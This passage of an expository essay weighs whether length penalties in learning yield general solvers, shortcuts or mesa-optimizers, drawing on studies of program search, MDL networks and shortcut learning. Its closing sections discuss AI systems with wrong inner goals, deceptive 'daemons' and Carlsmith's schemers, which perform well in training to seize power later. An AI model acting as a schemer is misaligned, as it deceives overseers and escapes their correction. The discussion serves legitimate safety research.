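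The extensions don't need testing on earlier tasks, because the search adds an instruction only when a running program reaches the end of its code and requests one. The frozen program solved the earlier tasks without requesting more code, so on those tasks it never reaches instructions added later.

Dividing the time between two searches, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and undoing each tested program's changes to memory each slow the method by at most a factor of 2. Apart from hardware overhead, the method is therefore at most eight times slower than an ideal search that gives each program time in proportion to its probability. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* calls the method optimal in this sense.

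Schmidhuber tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which n disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until all the disks are on the third peg. This takes at least 2^n - 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. At the time, AI planners that searched through sequences of moves tended to fail above 15 disks. But one short rule generates the solution for any number of disks: move the top n - 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the n - 1 disks on top of it.

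At first, the search ran for a week on a personal computer without getting beyond three disks. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks before the puzzle. The nth task required a program to write k 1s followed by k 2s for every k up to n.

The search solved the first five easy tasks by patching the previous program with a few more instructions each time, which produced a 26-instruction program that worked for k up to 5. For the sixth task, it found a new five-instruction program that calls itself and works for every k. By then, finding the general rule took less searching than finding another patch. The parity example has the same kind of crossover at 60 labels.

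The search solved all 30 easy tasks in about 0.3 days and then moved on to the puzzle. For two disks, it found a program that Schmidhuber calls "somewhat bizarre". For three disks, about three days after the experiment began, it found a program of ten instructions that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The search then reused this program for every puzzle up to 30 disks.

The easy tasks helped because the first three of the solver's ten instructions raise the probability of every instruction that occurs in the frozen program for 1s and 2s. The other seven set up the recursive rule. The whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(-11), whereas the seven essential instructions alone would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^(-14). Experience thus made a solver about 2,000 times as probable, which is equivalent to shortening its code by 11 bits.

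But Schmidhuber had also built a good deal of knowledge into the language. Every program received the number of disks and a label for each peg as inputs. Besides 68 general instructions, the language had one for moving a disk and two for exchanging the roles of pegs. Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the instruction that begins a new procedure was especially helpful. The procedure stops automatically when its input is 0 and otherwise subtracts 1 from it, so this one instruction supplies both the countdown and the stopping condition that the Hanoi rule needs.

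Schmidhuber also raised the probabilities of some instructions by hand, including those needed to call the puzzle's special instructions. The first three instructions of the final program were all among those he raised. Each had a probability of 74/511 instead of the 1/73 it would have had if all instructions had started out equal, which made the three together about 1,200 times as probable. This increase is roughly as large as the gain from experience.

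The order of the tasks mattered too. The method doesn't generate easier tasks on its own, and solving a badly chosen sequence can take longer than solving the final task alone. Schmidhuber acknowledges all this and suggests that the search time measures how well the initial language suits the task.

Even so, nobody gave the search the solution. It selected a program on puzzles with one, two and three disks, and that program is correct for any number of disks. The experiment supports the view that short programs solve the problem in general for tasks whose rule is only a few instructions long in the language provided.

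### Recurrent networks with short codes

Both systems look for programs that fit every example exactly. When the data are partly random, a search has to weigh length against fit, as the two-part code does. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry values from each step to the next.

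The experiments used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After each symbol, the network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and |D:H| is the total surprisal (negative log probability) of the symbols that actually come next.

The search was a genetic algorithm that started from 125,000 random networks. It repeatedly compared two networks, kept the one with the shorter two-part code, and replaced the other with a mutated copy of the winner. A mutation could add or remove units and connections, change a weight, or change the function a unit computes.

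From 500 training strings, each with at most 22 a's, the search found a network for aⁿbⁿ with a single hidden unit. The unit counts by adding 1 to its value for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. Lan and colleagues tested the network on strings with up to about 1,000 more a's than any in training, and it made no mistakes on the symbols that the rule determines. They also trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, and the best got 99.8% of those symbols right.

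The networks found under MDL were small enough for Lan and colleagues to trace the value of every unit and prove general results. For every string in the language, the aⁿbⁿ network's probabilities are right to within one in a million. Another network, selected on the sums of pairs of whole numbers up to 20, correctly adds any two binary numbers.

These proofs establish much more than the Occam bound, which limits only the average error on the training distribution. About one in 2,500 strings from that distribution has more than 22 a's, so a network could fail on all such strings and still have a very low average error. The network found under MDL is correct on these strings too, presumably because a counter with no upper limit takes fewer bits to encode than one that stops at 22.

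The search did less well on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested parentheses and square brackets. Counting is enough for Dyck-1, which has only one kind of bracket. In Dyck-2, the network must also keep track of which kind to close next, and this requires a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. Lan and colleagues built such a network by hand. It stores the stack as a single number in base 3. When the network reads an opening bracket, it multiplies the number by 3 and adds 1 or 2, depending on the kind of bracket. When it reads a closing bracket, it divides the number by 3. The current number's remainder when divided by 3 always identifies the bracket to close next.

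The genetic search never found a working stack. The two-part code of its best network was 148,497 bits long, compared with 147,804 for the correct, hand-built network. The correct network therefore had the better MDL score, so the failure was in the search. Lan and colleagues suggest that half a stack may be useless, in which case the search cannot build a whole one through a series of small improvements.

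Starting from a correct network makes it possible to test the objective separately. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a correct network for aⁿbⁿ by hand, using an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. They compared its score with those of networks that had slightly different weights. The correct network was an optimum under MDL, but not under prediction error alone or with either of two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares). The best LSTM from ordinary training first failed at 73 a's.

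### Starting from a perfect network

Abudy and colleagues extended this test to six languages. Besides aⁿbⁿ, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, they used aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Toy-English (with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep") and an arithmetic language of nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)). For each language, they had a perfect network, meaning one whose probabilities matched the true ones at every step. They or Lan and colleagues had built three of these networks by hand, and earlier MDL searches had found the other three.

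They put the perfect network into a population of random ones and ran a genetic search for up to 25,000 generations with each of four objectives. Three combined prediction error with a penalty: network length (MDL), L1 or L2. The fourth used prediction error alone but limited networks to three times the length of the perfect one. A good objective should lead the search to keep the perfect network or replace it with one that is just as good.

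For each selected network, Abudy and colleagues calculated the average surprise on a large test set that included every string up to a certain length, weighted by its true probability. Each gap in the table is the percentage by which this average exceeds the true rule's, which is the optimum. A gap can be slightly negative because the test sets are finite.

| Language | Perfect network, bits | MDL network, bits | Gap, MDL | Gap, L1 | Gap, L2 | Gap, size cap only |
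|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 | -0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy-English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL had the smallest test gap on every language. The other objectives let networks grow and fit chance patterns in the training sample. On Toy-English, the network selected with only a size cap predicted the training strings 4.0% better than the true rule, and the test strings 39.4% worse. It had grown to 2,625 bits, about three times the length of the perfect network.

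The exact size of the larger gaps is less informative than their direction. In most of these cases, the network assigned zero probability to a symbol that then occurred, which makes the surprise infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10^(-10), or about 33 bits of surprise, and a different replacement would have changed the percentages. They also list only one random seed, so each figure appears to come from a single run.

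In a second experiment, mutations could change only the network's weights and biases (constants added to a unit's input), not its structure. On aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, all four objectives now stayed within 0.2% of the optimum. The differences remained large on Toy-English, where the gap was 0.8% under MDL, 12.7% under L1 and 39.3% under L2. MDL's advantage therefore doesn't come only from removing unnecessary units. Gradient descent cannot optimize network length directly, so Abudy and colleagues ran it only with the other objectives. It also moved away from the perfect networks.

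MDL did not always keep the perfect network either. It cut the three hand-built networks to roughly half their length. The shorter arithmetic network predicted as well as the original, but the shorter Dyck-2 and Toy-English networks were slightly wrong.

On Dyck-2, the smaller network saved 252 bits in |H| and added about 9 bits to |D:H|, so its total code was 243 bits shorter. MDL was working as intended, because with 500 training strings, describing the exact rule took more bits than correcting the approximation's errors. More data would eventually reverse this. The second experiment produced a 490-bit network for Dyck-2 that was still perfect, 163 bits longer than the slightly wrong one. If errors kept adding bits at the same rate, the perfect network would have the shorter total code with about 19 times as many training strings.

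Toy-English is a harder case for this view. The smaller network was 456 bits shorter than the perfect one and predicted the training strings very slightly better. Yet it assigned zero probability to at least one correct symbol in the test set, and so ruled out a grammatical sentence. Abudy and colleagues argue that approximating the general rule differs from getting the rule wrong, and that some of the networks selected under MDL contain working counters and stacks. This is a reasonable defence of slightly inaccurate probabilities, but it is harder to apply to a network that gives a valid sentence zero probability.

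Starting a search from a perfect network tests the objective rather than the search. When the search abandons that network for a worse one, as it did under L1 and L2, the objective must have given the worse one a better score. When the search keeps the perfect network, the objective may favor it, or the search may have missed a shorter network that is wrong. The three perfect networks that MDL left at the same length were the three that earlier MDL searches had found, so there may have been little left to shorten. This test doesn't show whether a search can reach a perfect network from a random start, and for Dyck-2 Lan and colleagues' search could not.

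Other conditions were also favorable. Abudy and colleagues let the search use the same special functions as the perfect networks, including the remainder after division by 3 for Dyck-2. They generated the training strings at random from grammars only a few lines long, so every language had a short exact rule and the strings were a fair sample of the language, apart from a length limit in some cases.

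## The case that short programs are shortcuts

According to the second view, fair samples like Abudy and colleagues' randomly generated strings are unusual. A length penalty rewards the shortest account of the data, and data usually contain regularities that come from how, when or where people collected them. A rule based on one of these regularities can easily be shorter than the rule for the task. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) mentions a system whose predictions of pneumonia relied on a metal token in the radiographs, which is much easier to describe than a diseased lung.

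### Where the shortcut takes over

In the parity example, a 60-bit program gives the right label for every 16-bit string. Suppose the last bit of the string also equals the label in 90% of the sample. A program that returns the last bit takes 20 bits, but the sender must then correct its errors. If a rule is wrong on a fraction ε of the examples, the corrections take about H(ε) bits per label, where

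$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

For ε = 0.1 this is 0.469 bits per label, so the shortcut takes 20 + 0.469n bits for n labels. Guessing, which means sending the labels without a rule, takes n bits.

| Examples | Guessing | Last-bit rule | Parity program | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 34.1 | 60 | Guessing |
| 60 | 60 | 48.1 | 60 | Last-bit rule |
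| 100 | 100 | 66.9 | 60 | Parity program |

The search selects guessing with fewer than 38 examples, the last-bit rule with 38 to 85, and the parity program with 86 or more. Without the shortcut, it selects the parity program with 61 or more.

The second crossing point is 40/H(ε), where 40 is the difference in length between the two programs. It rises quickly as exceptions become rarer. If the last bit is wrong on 1% of the sample, the shortcut gives the shorter total description until about 495 examples, and at 0.1% until about 3,500. If the last bit is never wrong, the shortcut takes 20 bits at every sample size, so the parity program never gives a shorter description.

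The example contains two different failures. If the shortcut has exceptions, choosing it is underfitting, because the sample is too small to justify the extra bits of a better rule. Abudy and colleagues' slightly wrong network for Dyck-2 is a case of underfitting. More data from the same source fixes this. If the shortcut has no exceptions, the data are confounded. The two rules agree on everything the source produces, so only different data can separate them, such as strings whose last bit differs from their parity.

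### When networks give up a shortcut

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether neural networks switch rules at the sample size where a two-part code would. The networks classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not. A digit's shape always determined the label, and its color matched the label in 75% of the images.

To measure each rule's length, Marty and colleagues scrambled every feature except one and trained networks on larger and larger samples. They then added up the extra surprisal from before a network had fully learned the feature. This method applies the prequential code, in which a rule is short if a network can learn it from few examples. These lengths, together with each rule's error rate, predict the sample size at which the shape rule should replace the color rule.

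Marty and colleagues then trained ordinary networks and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see which one the networks' accuracy depended on. The networks relied on color when trained on small samples and on shape when trained on larger ones. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts because they can use both features at once.

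This is good evidence that the trade-off between a rule's length and its errors predicts when a network stops using a shortcut, at least for small networks on a toy task. It is weaker evidence about program length, because the measured lengths come from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature, and a feature that is easy for a network to learn does not necessarily have a short program.

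In a second experiment, the shortcut was longer than the intended rule. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. Color alone could not predict the label, because green meant a low label in half the images and a high label in the other half. But each image had one of 100 pixel patterns along its edge that identified its half. A network that memorized the patterns could combine them with color to predict every label, including the flipped ones. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sample sizes and fell as the networks learned the patterns. A length penalty therefore protects against this kind of shortcut, but loses that effect as the amount of data grows.

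### Several perfect features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues studied networks trained on data in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0.5 for chance. When they randomized the simplest feature in the test data, AUC fell to about 0.5. When they randomized all the other features instead, it stayed at 1.00. The networks had therefore ignored every feature except the simplest, whether they were fully connected, convolutional or recurrent.

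Geirhos and colleagues' review of shortcut learning appeared in the same year, and much of the later work builds on these two papers. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets, because there is no general definition of a feature and features are easier to specify in constructed data. The size of the effect in natural data is therefore less certain. However, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias toward simplicity can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group of examples is more complex for the model than another.

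Larger models don't necessarily do better when the training data contains shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes training language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. On a dataset without shortcuts, the larger model scored 83.1% after supervised training and the smaller one 77.4%. On datasets with shortcuts, the larger model did no better than the smaller one, which the paper attributes to simple heuristics needing little capacity. The larger model also scored slightly higher on data with shortcuts when it answered directly (96.1%) than when it reasoned first (94.3%), although reasoning first was consistently best on data without shortcuts. The high scores on datasets with shortcuts were misleading, since training on those datasets harmed generalization and sometimes made models worse on other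 tests.

### A shortcut that must fail

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training data and is shorter than the intended rule. One of their examples is the set of strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data are all strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 belong to the set. A lookup table of these two strings can be shorter than a rule that counts, so the table is the shortcut here.

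They also prove that some shortcuts must fail. Suppose the right answer depends on only part of the input, such as one subproblem within a long calculation, and consider the shortest rule that reads only this part and fits the training data. If a shorter rule reads the whole input and also fits, it must give a wrong answer to at least one training subproblem when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, one could apply it to only the relevant part and still fit the data, which contradicts the assumption that the first rule was the shortest to do so.

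In the accompanying experiment, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) evaluated nested expressions whose answers were single digits. One version read the full record of the calculation so far, and the other read only the current subproblem. With enough data, both were nearly perfect on new expressions from the training distribution. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, because the Occam bounds for the two versions differ only by a constant factor.

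The versions differed on longer calculations. When the record was 1.25 to 1.5 times the length limit used in training, the version that read everything got 24.5% right and the other got 99.3%. Beyond five times the limit, they got 9.7% and 76.4%. Shortcuts may not explain the entire gap, because the version that read everything was also reading longer inputs than any in its training. The other version's accuracy also dropped when some of its subproblems became longer than those in training.

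### Too good to be true

Dagaev and colleagues turn the second view into a training method. They assume that a simple solution to a hard problem will probably fail in other contexts, and they call this the too-good-to-be-true prior. Evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as object recognition, and engineers have worked on them for decades, so a trivial solution is implausible. A very short program that fits the data is the best possible result under a length penalty, but this prior is a reason to distrust it.

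Dagaev and colleagues train a network that is too small to learn much beyond superficial features and see how well it does. On handwritten digits with a color cue, the small network got 97.0% right and a network with 56 layers got 99.9%. The large network's accuracy fell to 38.4% on digits without the cue. They regard the narrow gap between the two networks on colored digits as the warning sign. The sign is not very clear here, because the gap was also fairly narrow when both networks were trained and tested on ordinary digits, where the small network got 90.8% and the large one 99.6%.

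The small network was more useful for choosing what the large one should learn from. Dagaev and colleagues took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and added a cue to 30% of the training images. One kind of cue was a line of three pixels, red for one class and blue for the other. They then trained the large network with each image weighted by the probability that the small network would misclassify it.

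After ordinary training, the large network did poorly on test images with the cues swapped between the classes. After weighted training, it did about equally well with swapped cues, correct cues and no cues. The method depended on the first network being small. Its weights were enough to tell whether an image had a cue in about 91% of cases. Weights from a large network were enough in only 70%, no better than assuming that no image has a cue.

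The benefit was greatest for pairs of classes that were hard to tell apart. On easy pairs, the small network may have learned real differences between the objects, in which case the weighting suppressed useful images too. There is no general procedure for choosing the small network's size, and Dagaev and colleagues say the choice depends partly on one's beliefs about the structure of the world. The prior also depends on the problem being hard. It would cast doubt on Schmidhuber's four-symbol program for counting, which is correct on every input.

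### Larger trees that fit equally well

A shortcut fails when the data change, but Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, questions whether shorter models are more accurate even when the data stay the same. Webb worked with decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its attributes. A standard program called C4.5 built each tree, and a second program added branches covering only combinations of values that did not occur in the training data. The larger tree therefore gave the same answers on those data as the original. The second program labeled the new branches based on training cases that were similar in some respect. Choosing the shorter of two trees that fit equally well would rule out every such addition.

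Webb divided each of 13 datasets into training and test cases 100 times. On 12 of them, the larger trees were more accurate on average, but the gains were small. On a diabetes dataset, the average tree grew from 165 to 239 nodes, and accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.3%. Webb repeated the comparison with pruned trees, from which C4.5 had removed some branches. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed a statistically significant gain and two a significant loss.

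But Webb's results also include evidence for shorter trees. Pruning raised C4.5's average accuracy on nine datasets and lowered it on one. On a credit-rating dataset, pruning cut the average tree from 118 nodes to 51 and raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.1%, while adding branches to the unpruned tree raised accuracy only to 83.0%. These results support the two-part code, which gives up some fit to get a shorter model. They don't refute Webb's claim, which concerns trees that give identical answers on the training data, because pruning can change those answers.

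Webb also objects that length depends on wording. "Age 20 to 40" and "age 20 to 30 or 30 to 40" are the same rule, so they are equally accurate, but the second is longer. This objection doesn't apply to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the same for both wordings. Webb accepts that simple hypotheses are easier to understand, communicate and use, but considers these practical advantages the only justification for preferring them.

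Domingos argues in *Beyond Occam's Razor* that the expected error of a hypothesis depends on the search that found it, so the same hypothesis can deserve more trust after one search than after another. Two versions of this idea significantly improved the accuracy of a program that learns rules. His argument agrees with the Occam bound, which depends on the number of candidates rather than their length as such. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* concludes that this type of learning theory provides no epistemic justification for Occam's razor.

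### Lucky rules in noisy data

Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that a two-part code can keep selecting a bad rule no matter how much data it gets. In their construction, each input is an endless list of bits, and each candidate rule returns one of those bits as the label. Suppose the first rule is wrong on a random 20% of examples. All the other rules are right on the 40% of examples that are easy and no better than a coin toss on the remaining 60%, so each has an error of 30%.

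A sample of 1,000 examples contains about 600 hard ones. Among the first 2^600 or so of the other rules, one probably gets all 600 right by luck. That rule takes about 600 bits to identify and makes no mistakes in the sample. The first rule takes only a few bits to identify, but listing its 200 mistakes takes about 720 more. The two-part code therefore selects the lucky rule, which will be wrong on 30% of new examples. With 2,000 examples, both totals roughly double, and the code selects another lucky rule.

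Grünwald and Langford's construction can keep the selected rule's error at almost 36% when the best rule's error is 20%. Zhu and Srebro (2025) calculated the exact worst-case limit in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*. It is 1 - 2^(-H(ε)) when the best rule has error ε, or about 39% for ε = 0.2.

The theorem requires an infinite set of rules, a code whose lengths grow slowly along the list, and a model class in which no model is right. The two-part code treats the first rule's mistakes as pure noise, equally likely on every input, but in the construction the other bits contain further information about the label. When some rule plus pure noise does describe the source, MDL finds it under very broad conditions. Grünwald and Langford reply that people use these methods with wrong models all the time, because they rarely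 know how the noise arises. They concede that more sensible codes for hypotheses might avoid the problem.

The lucky rule is long and is selected because the length penalty is too weak, so this result is not evidence that short programs are shortcuts. Zhu and Srebro multiply the length term by a weight and show that, with any constant weight, the error can stay above the best rule's. If the weight grows roughly as the square root of the sample size, the error converges to the best rule's or lower. If the weight grows as fast as the sample size, the search can underfit so badly that it does no better than guessing.

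A heavier penalty protects against long rules that fit by luck, but it also makes underfitting last longer because short shortcuts stay ahead for more examples. In the parity example, with a weight of √n, guessing would stay ahead until about 1,400 examples instead of 38, and the last-bit rule until about 7,300 instead of 85.

### The cost of exceptions

The main defense of length penalties is that a shortcut stops being short once the sender has to list its exceptions. In the original parity example, five exceptions among 500 strings were enough to put the parity program ahead of a 20-bit shortcut. Each exception takes more bits to identify in a larger sample, so fewer are enough. In a sample of a million, two exceptions take about 59 bits, more than the 40 bits that the shortcut saves. In a very large sample, a couple of counterexamples are therefore enough for the penalty to favor the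 true rule over a shortcut, if the true rule fits them and the labels contain no errors.

The reply also applies to shortcuts that a program uses in addition to the general rule. In Dagaev and colleagues' photographs, 70% of the training images had no cue, so the large network still had to learn to recognize the objects. Code for detecting the cue would make a program longer, and a length penalty would remove it unless it saved more bits on the labels than it added to the program. The pixel patterns in Marty and colleagues' second experiment show that this protection is limited. The savings grow with the sample, while the extra code stays the same length.

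Confounded data contain no exceptions to list, so the length penalty needs a different defence there. No method can tell from such data alone which rule is right, so the penalty does not cause the ambiguity. But it always resolves the ambiguity toward the shorter rule. This works well if the true rule tends to be shorter than the accidental ones, as in strings from a small grammar, and badly if it tends to be longer, as in radiographs. Program synthesis has the same difficulty when a program fits the few examples a user gave and fails on the next.

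People can change the data or the inputs instead of the penalty. Marty and colleagues' theory predicts that more varied training environments will reduce the data needed to abandon a shortcut, because the shortcut will make more errors. It also suggests that pretraining on varied data will help by making the true rule shorter for the network learning it. Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut from the input by showing the network only the current subproblem. This requires knowing in advance which part of the input matters.

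## The case that short programs pursue goals of their own

A shortcut fails by giving wrong answers, but a program with an inner search can also fail by finding effective ways to reach something nobody asked for. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs makes such solvers more likely. Their argument has four steps:

1. Good performance on some tasks requires a complex policy, or rule for choosing actions.
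2. The outer search favors short programs.
3. A search procedure plus an objective is a short description of a complex policy, because the program works out each action when it needs it instead of storing it.
4. On such tasks, the outer search therefore favors mesa-optimizers.

"Complex" here has to mean that the policy is long when written out case by case. It cannot mean high Kolmogorov complexity, because a policy computed by a short search program has low Kolmogorov complexity by definition. In chess, a short program can compute such a policy, since there are far too many positions to list but a single strategy, guided tree search, plays well from all of them. This doesn't work for a classifier trained on random noise, because noise has no short description for a search to exploit.

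The argument shows that a search procedure can be shorter than a list of its results. But the outer search compares that procedure with every other program that does the task, including rules that neither store answers nor search for them.

### One long maze

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a program that must output a path through one particular maze. Storing the path takes one bit for each two-way junction. Suppose a general path-finder, which searches for a route through whatever maze it receives, takes 300 bits. If the path passes more than 300 junctions, the path-finder is shorter than the stored path, so a length penalty selects a program that can solve all mazes, even though the outer search used only one.

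This is the same kind of crossover as in the parity example, and it supports the general-solver view just as well. The path-finder's objective is to reach the end of the maze, which is what the programmers wanted.

The crossover also depends on which other programs are available. Suppose a 40-bit rule, "turn toward the exit", is right at 80% of junctions. Including corrections for the other 20%, it takes 40 + 0.722n bits for n junctions. This is the shortest description from about 144 junctions to about 360, so the path-finder needs 60 more junctions to become the shortest than it would without the rule.

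Another rival program keeps one hand on the wall, which works in any maze whose walls all join up. It follows a single route, dead ends included, and never compares it with alternatives, though one could call walking into a dead end and back a simple kind of search. If the task allows detours and the program takes 100 bits, it beats the path-finder in mazes of every size.

In the square-root example, by contrast, brute force took 12 bits and the direct rule took 24, so the searching program was shorter. Whether search is the shortest method depends on the task.

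### Effort in training and effort at run time

Hubinger and colleagues also have an argument from task variety, which doesn't mention length. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining options. The outer search can spend this effort on tuning the program in advance, or it can build a program that does some of the work itself on each case. Their toy model chooses the amount of inner search that gives each case the most optimization in total:

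$$x^* = \operatorname{arg\,max}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Here N is the number of task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. P is the total optimization, in bits, that the outer search applies, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The variable x is the optimization that the selected program performs on each instance when it runs, and f(x) is the optimization that the outer search must use to find a program capable of that. The remainder, P - f(x), goes into tuning and has to be shared among all N instances, while the selected program can apply all x bits to the instance it is solving. The best value of x is x*.

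Let P = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x, so that each bit of inner search takes 50 bits of outer search. The outer search can reach at most x = 20. The total per instance is 1,000/N + x(1 - 50/N), which rises with x when N is above 50 and falls when N is below 50.

| Instances (N) | Bits per instance without inner search (x = 0) | Bits per instance with maximum inner search (x = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
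| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

Inner search is therefore worthwhile once there are more than 50 instances. More training doesn't change this threshold, because P affects only how much inner search the outer search can produce. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, which follow fairly simple policies that evolution tuned directly, with animals whose nervous systems let them work out what to do in new surroundings.

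The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a different policy. If 200 instances fall into ten kinds, each handled by one policy, N is effectively 10 and inner search isn't worthwhile. If one rule handles them all, as the hand-on-the-wall rule does for many mazes, N is 1. The model thus leaves out general solvers that don't search. Hubinger and colleagues call many of its assumptions questionable and admit that N is somewhat vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels.

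They also point out that an inner search may not help until much of it is in place. An outer search that proceeds by small improvements could therefore miss it, as Lan and colleagues' genetic search never found a working stack for Dyck-2.

### Compressible policies in long form

A policy is compressible if some short program computes it, but a search may still return a longer one. For example, a few instructions could generate all 10,000 entries in a multiplication table for the numbers up to 100, but the table itself doesn't include 101 times 7.

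If the outer search penalizes every bit and is thorough enough, it will replace the table with the short form. Other pressures that people call simplicity may not have this effect. A penalty on the size of a network's weights makes the network's output change more smoothly with its input, but can leave its description as long as before. So even if mesa-optimizers are compressible and training produces compressible networks, those networks may not include any mesa-optimizers.

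The length of a search program also depends on the form it takes. In an ordinary programming language, a loop keeps the code short by repeating the same search step. A simple feedforward network has no loops and uses each weight once per input, so ten rounds of search need ten sets of weights. Recurrent networks can reuse their weights.

Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that the program with the shortest source code would be an optimizer, but say this is less clear for realistic training methods. They expect more pressure toward compression where selection acts on a short code that builds the solver, as evolution acts on DNA rather than directly on brains. Schmidhuber's search over programs that write a network's weights has the same structure.

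### Searching, having an objective, having the wrong one

People often treat three conclusions as one: that the program searches, that it represents an objective, and that this objective differs from the base objective. The compression argument is about the first, and evidence that some trained networks plan also bears mainly on the first.

A search needs some way to score its candidates, so a program that searches is already close to representing an objective. Behavior that consistently pursues the objective requires a larger step. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure for such behavior, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

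Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give a counterexample to the idea that any inner objective leads to strategic behavior. A hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate operation plans and a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches and has an explicit objective. But generating more plans would turn up ones that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than clever schemes to avoid lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's administrators. The counterexample is convincing, but it is less reassuring about safety, since a hospital that never operates also harms its patients.

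The conclusion that the objective is wrong needs a separate argument. A length penalty counts the length of the objective along with the rest of the program, so in the red-door example it selects whichever of "reach a door" and "reach something red" is shorter to write. If the program receives raw colors, a test for red might take 20 bits and a test for doors 120, so the penalty would favor the red-seeking planner by 100 bits. If the program already needs to recognize doors, for example to open them, it can refer to the existing test in a few bits, and "reach a door" may be the shorter objective.

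The comparison changes if some training mazes contain a red decoy that the red-seeking planner would go to instead of the door. With about 1,000 training mazes, each on a 32-by-32 grid, correcting each mistake takes about 10 bits to identify the maze and 10 to give the door's position. If there are more than five decoys, the corrections take more than the 100 bits that the red-seeking planner saves. If there are fewer, the penalty still selects that planner, despite its mistakes in training. *Patterning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning, where a Bayesian posterior can give more probability to a simple policy than to a more complex one that gets more reward. The paper suggests shaping the training data so that undesirable solutions become more complex.

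A mistaken objective therefore becomes likely under the same conditions as other shortcuts. Belrose and Pope are less worried about such mismatches. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. If the dots are usually flies, evolution would favor a frog that snaps at either. They reply that selection needs only to produce the right behavior in situations the system is likely to meet. This answers the puzzle for the frog, but not for a planner later put in a maze with blue doors.

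*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that known cases of goals generalizing wrongly are mild and that many involve very simple systems. In one such error, a system collects keys and ignores the chests they open. The paper notes that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. A model that can explain the mistake might still make it, but its explanation suggests that it already represents the intended goal, in which case referring to that goal should take few bits.

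The mismatch can also take a more dangerous form. In *Open question*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses "daemons", agents that arise inside a selected program and do well for reasons of their own. In his account, some daemons pursue something that leads to good performance, just as a taste for food helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. Others pursue something that good performance brings, as when an agent predicts well only because doing so lets it survive. Christiano has usually considered the first kind much more likely but easier to handle, because testing in a wide range of situations should reveal the difference between the agent's goal and good performance. The second kind has a reason to keep performing well until it can stop without being caught.

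### Counting possible goals

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls AI systems "schemers" if they perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The main argument for expecting schemers is a counting argument. A system needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward without scheming, whereas a schemer can have almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal, because performing well now would help with nearly all of them. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible systems that get high reward, so training may well select one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which holds that because there are many ways to be a schemer, the possibility should be taken seriously unless something rules it out.

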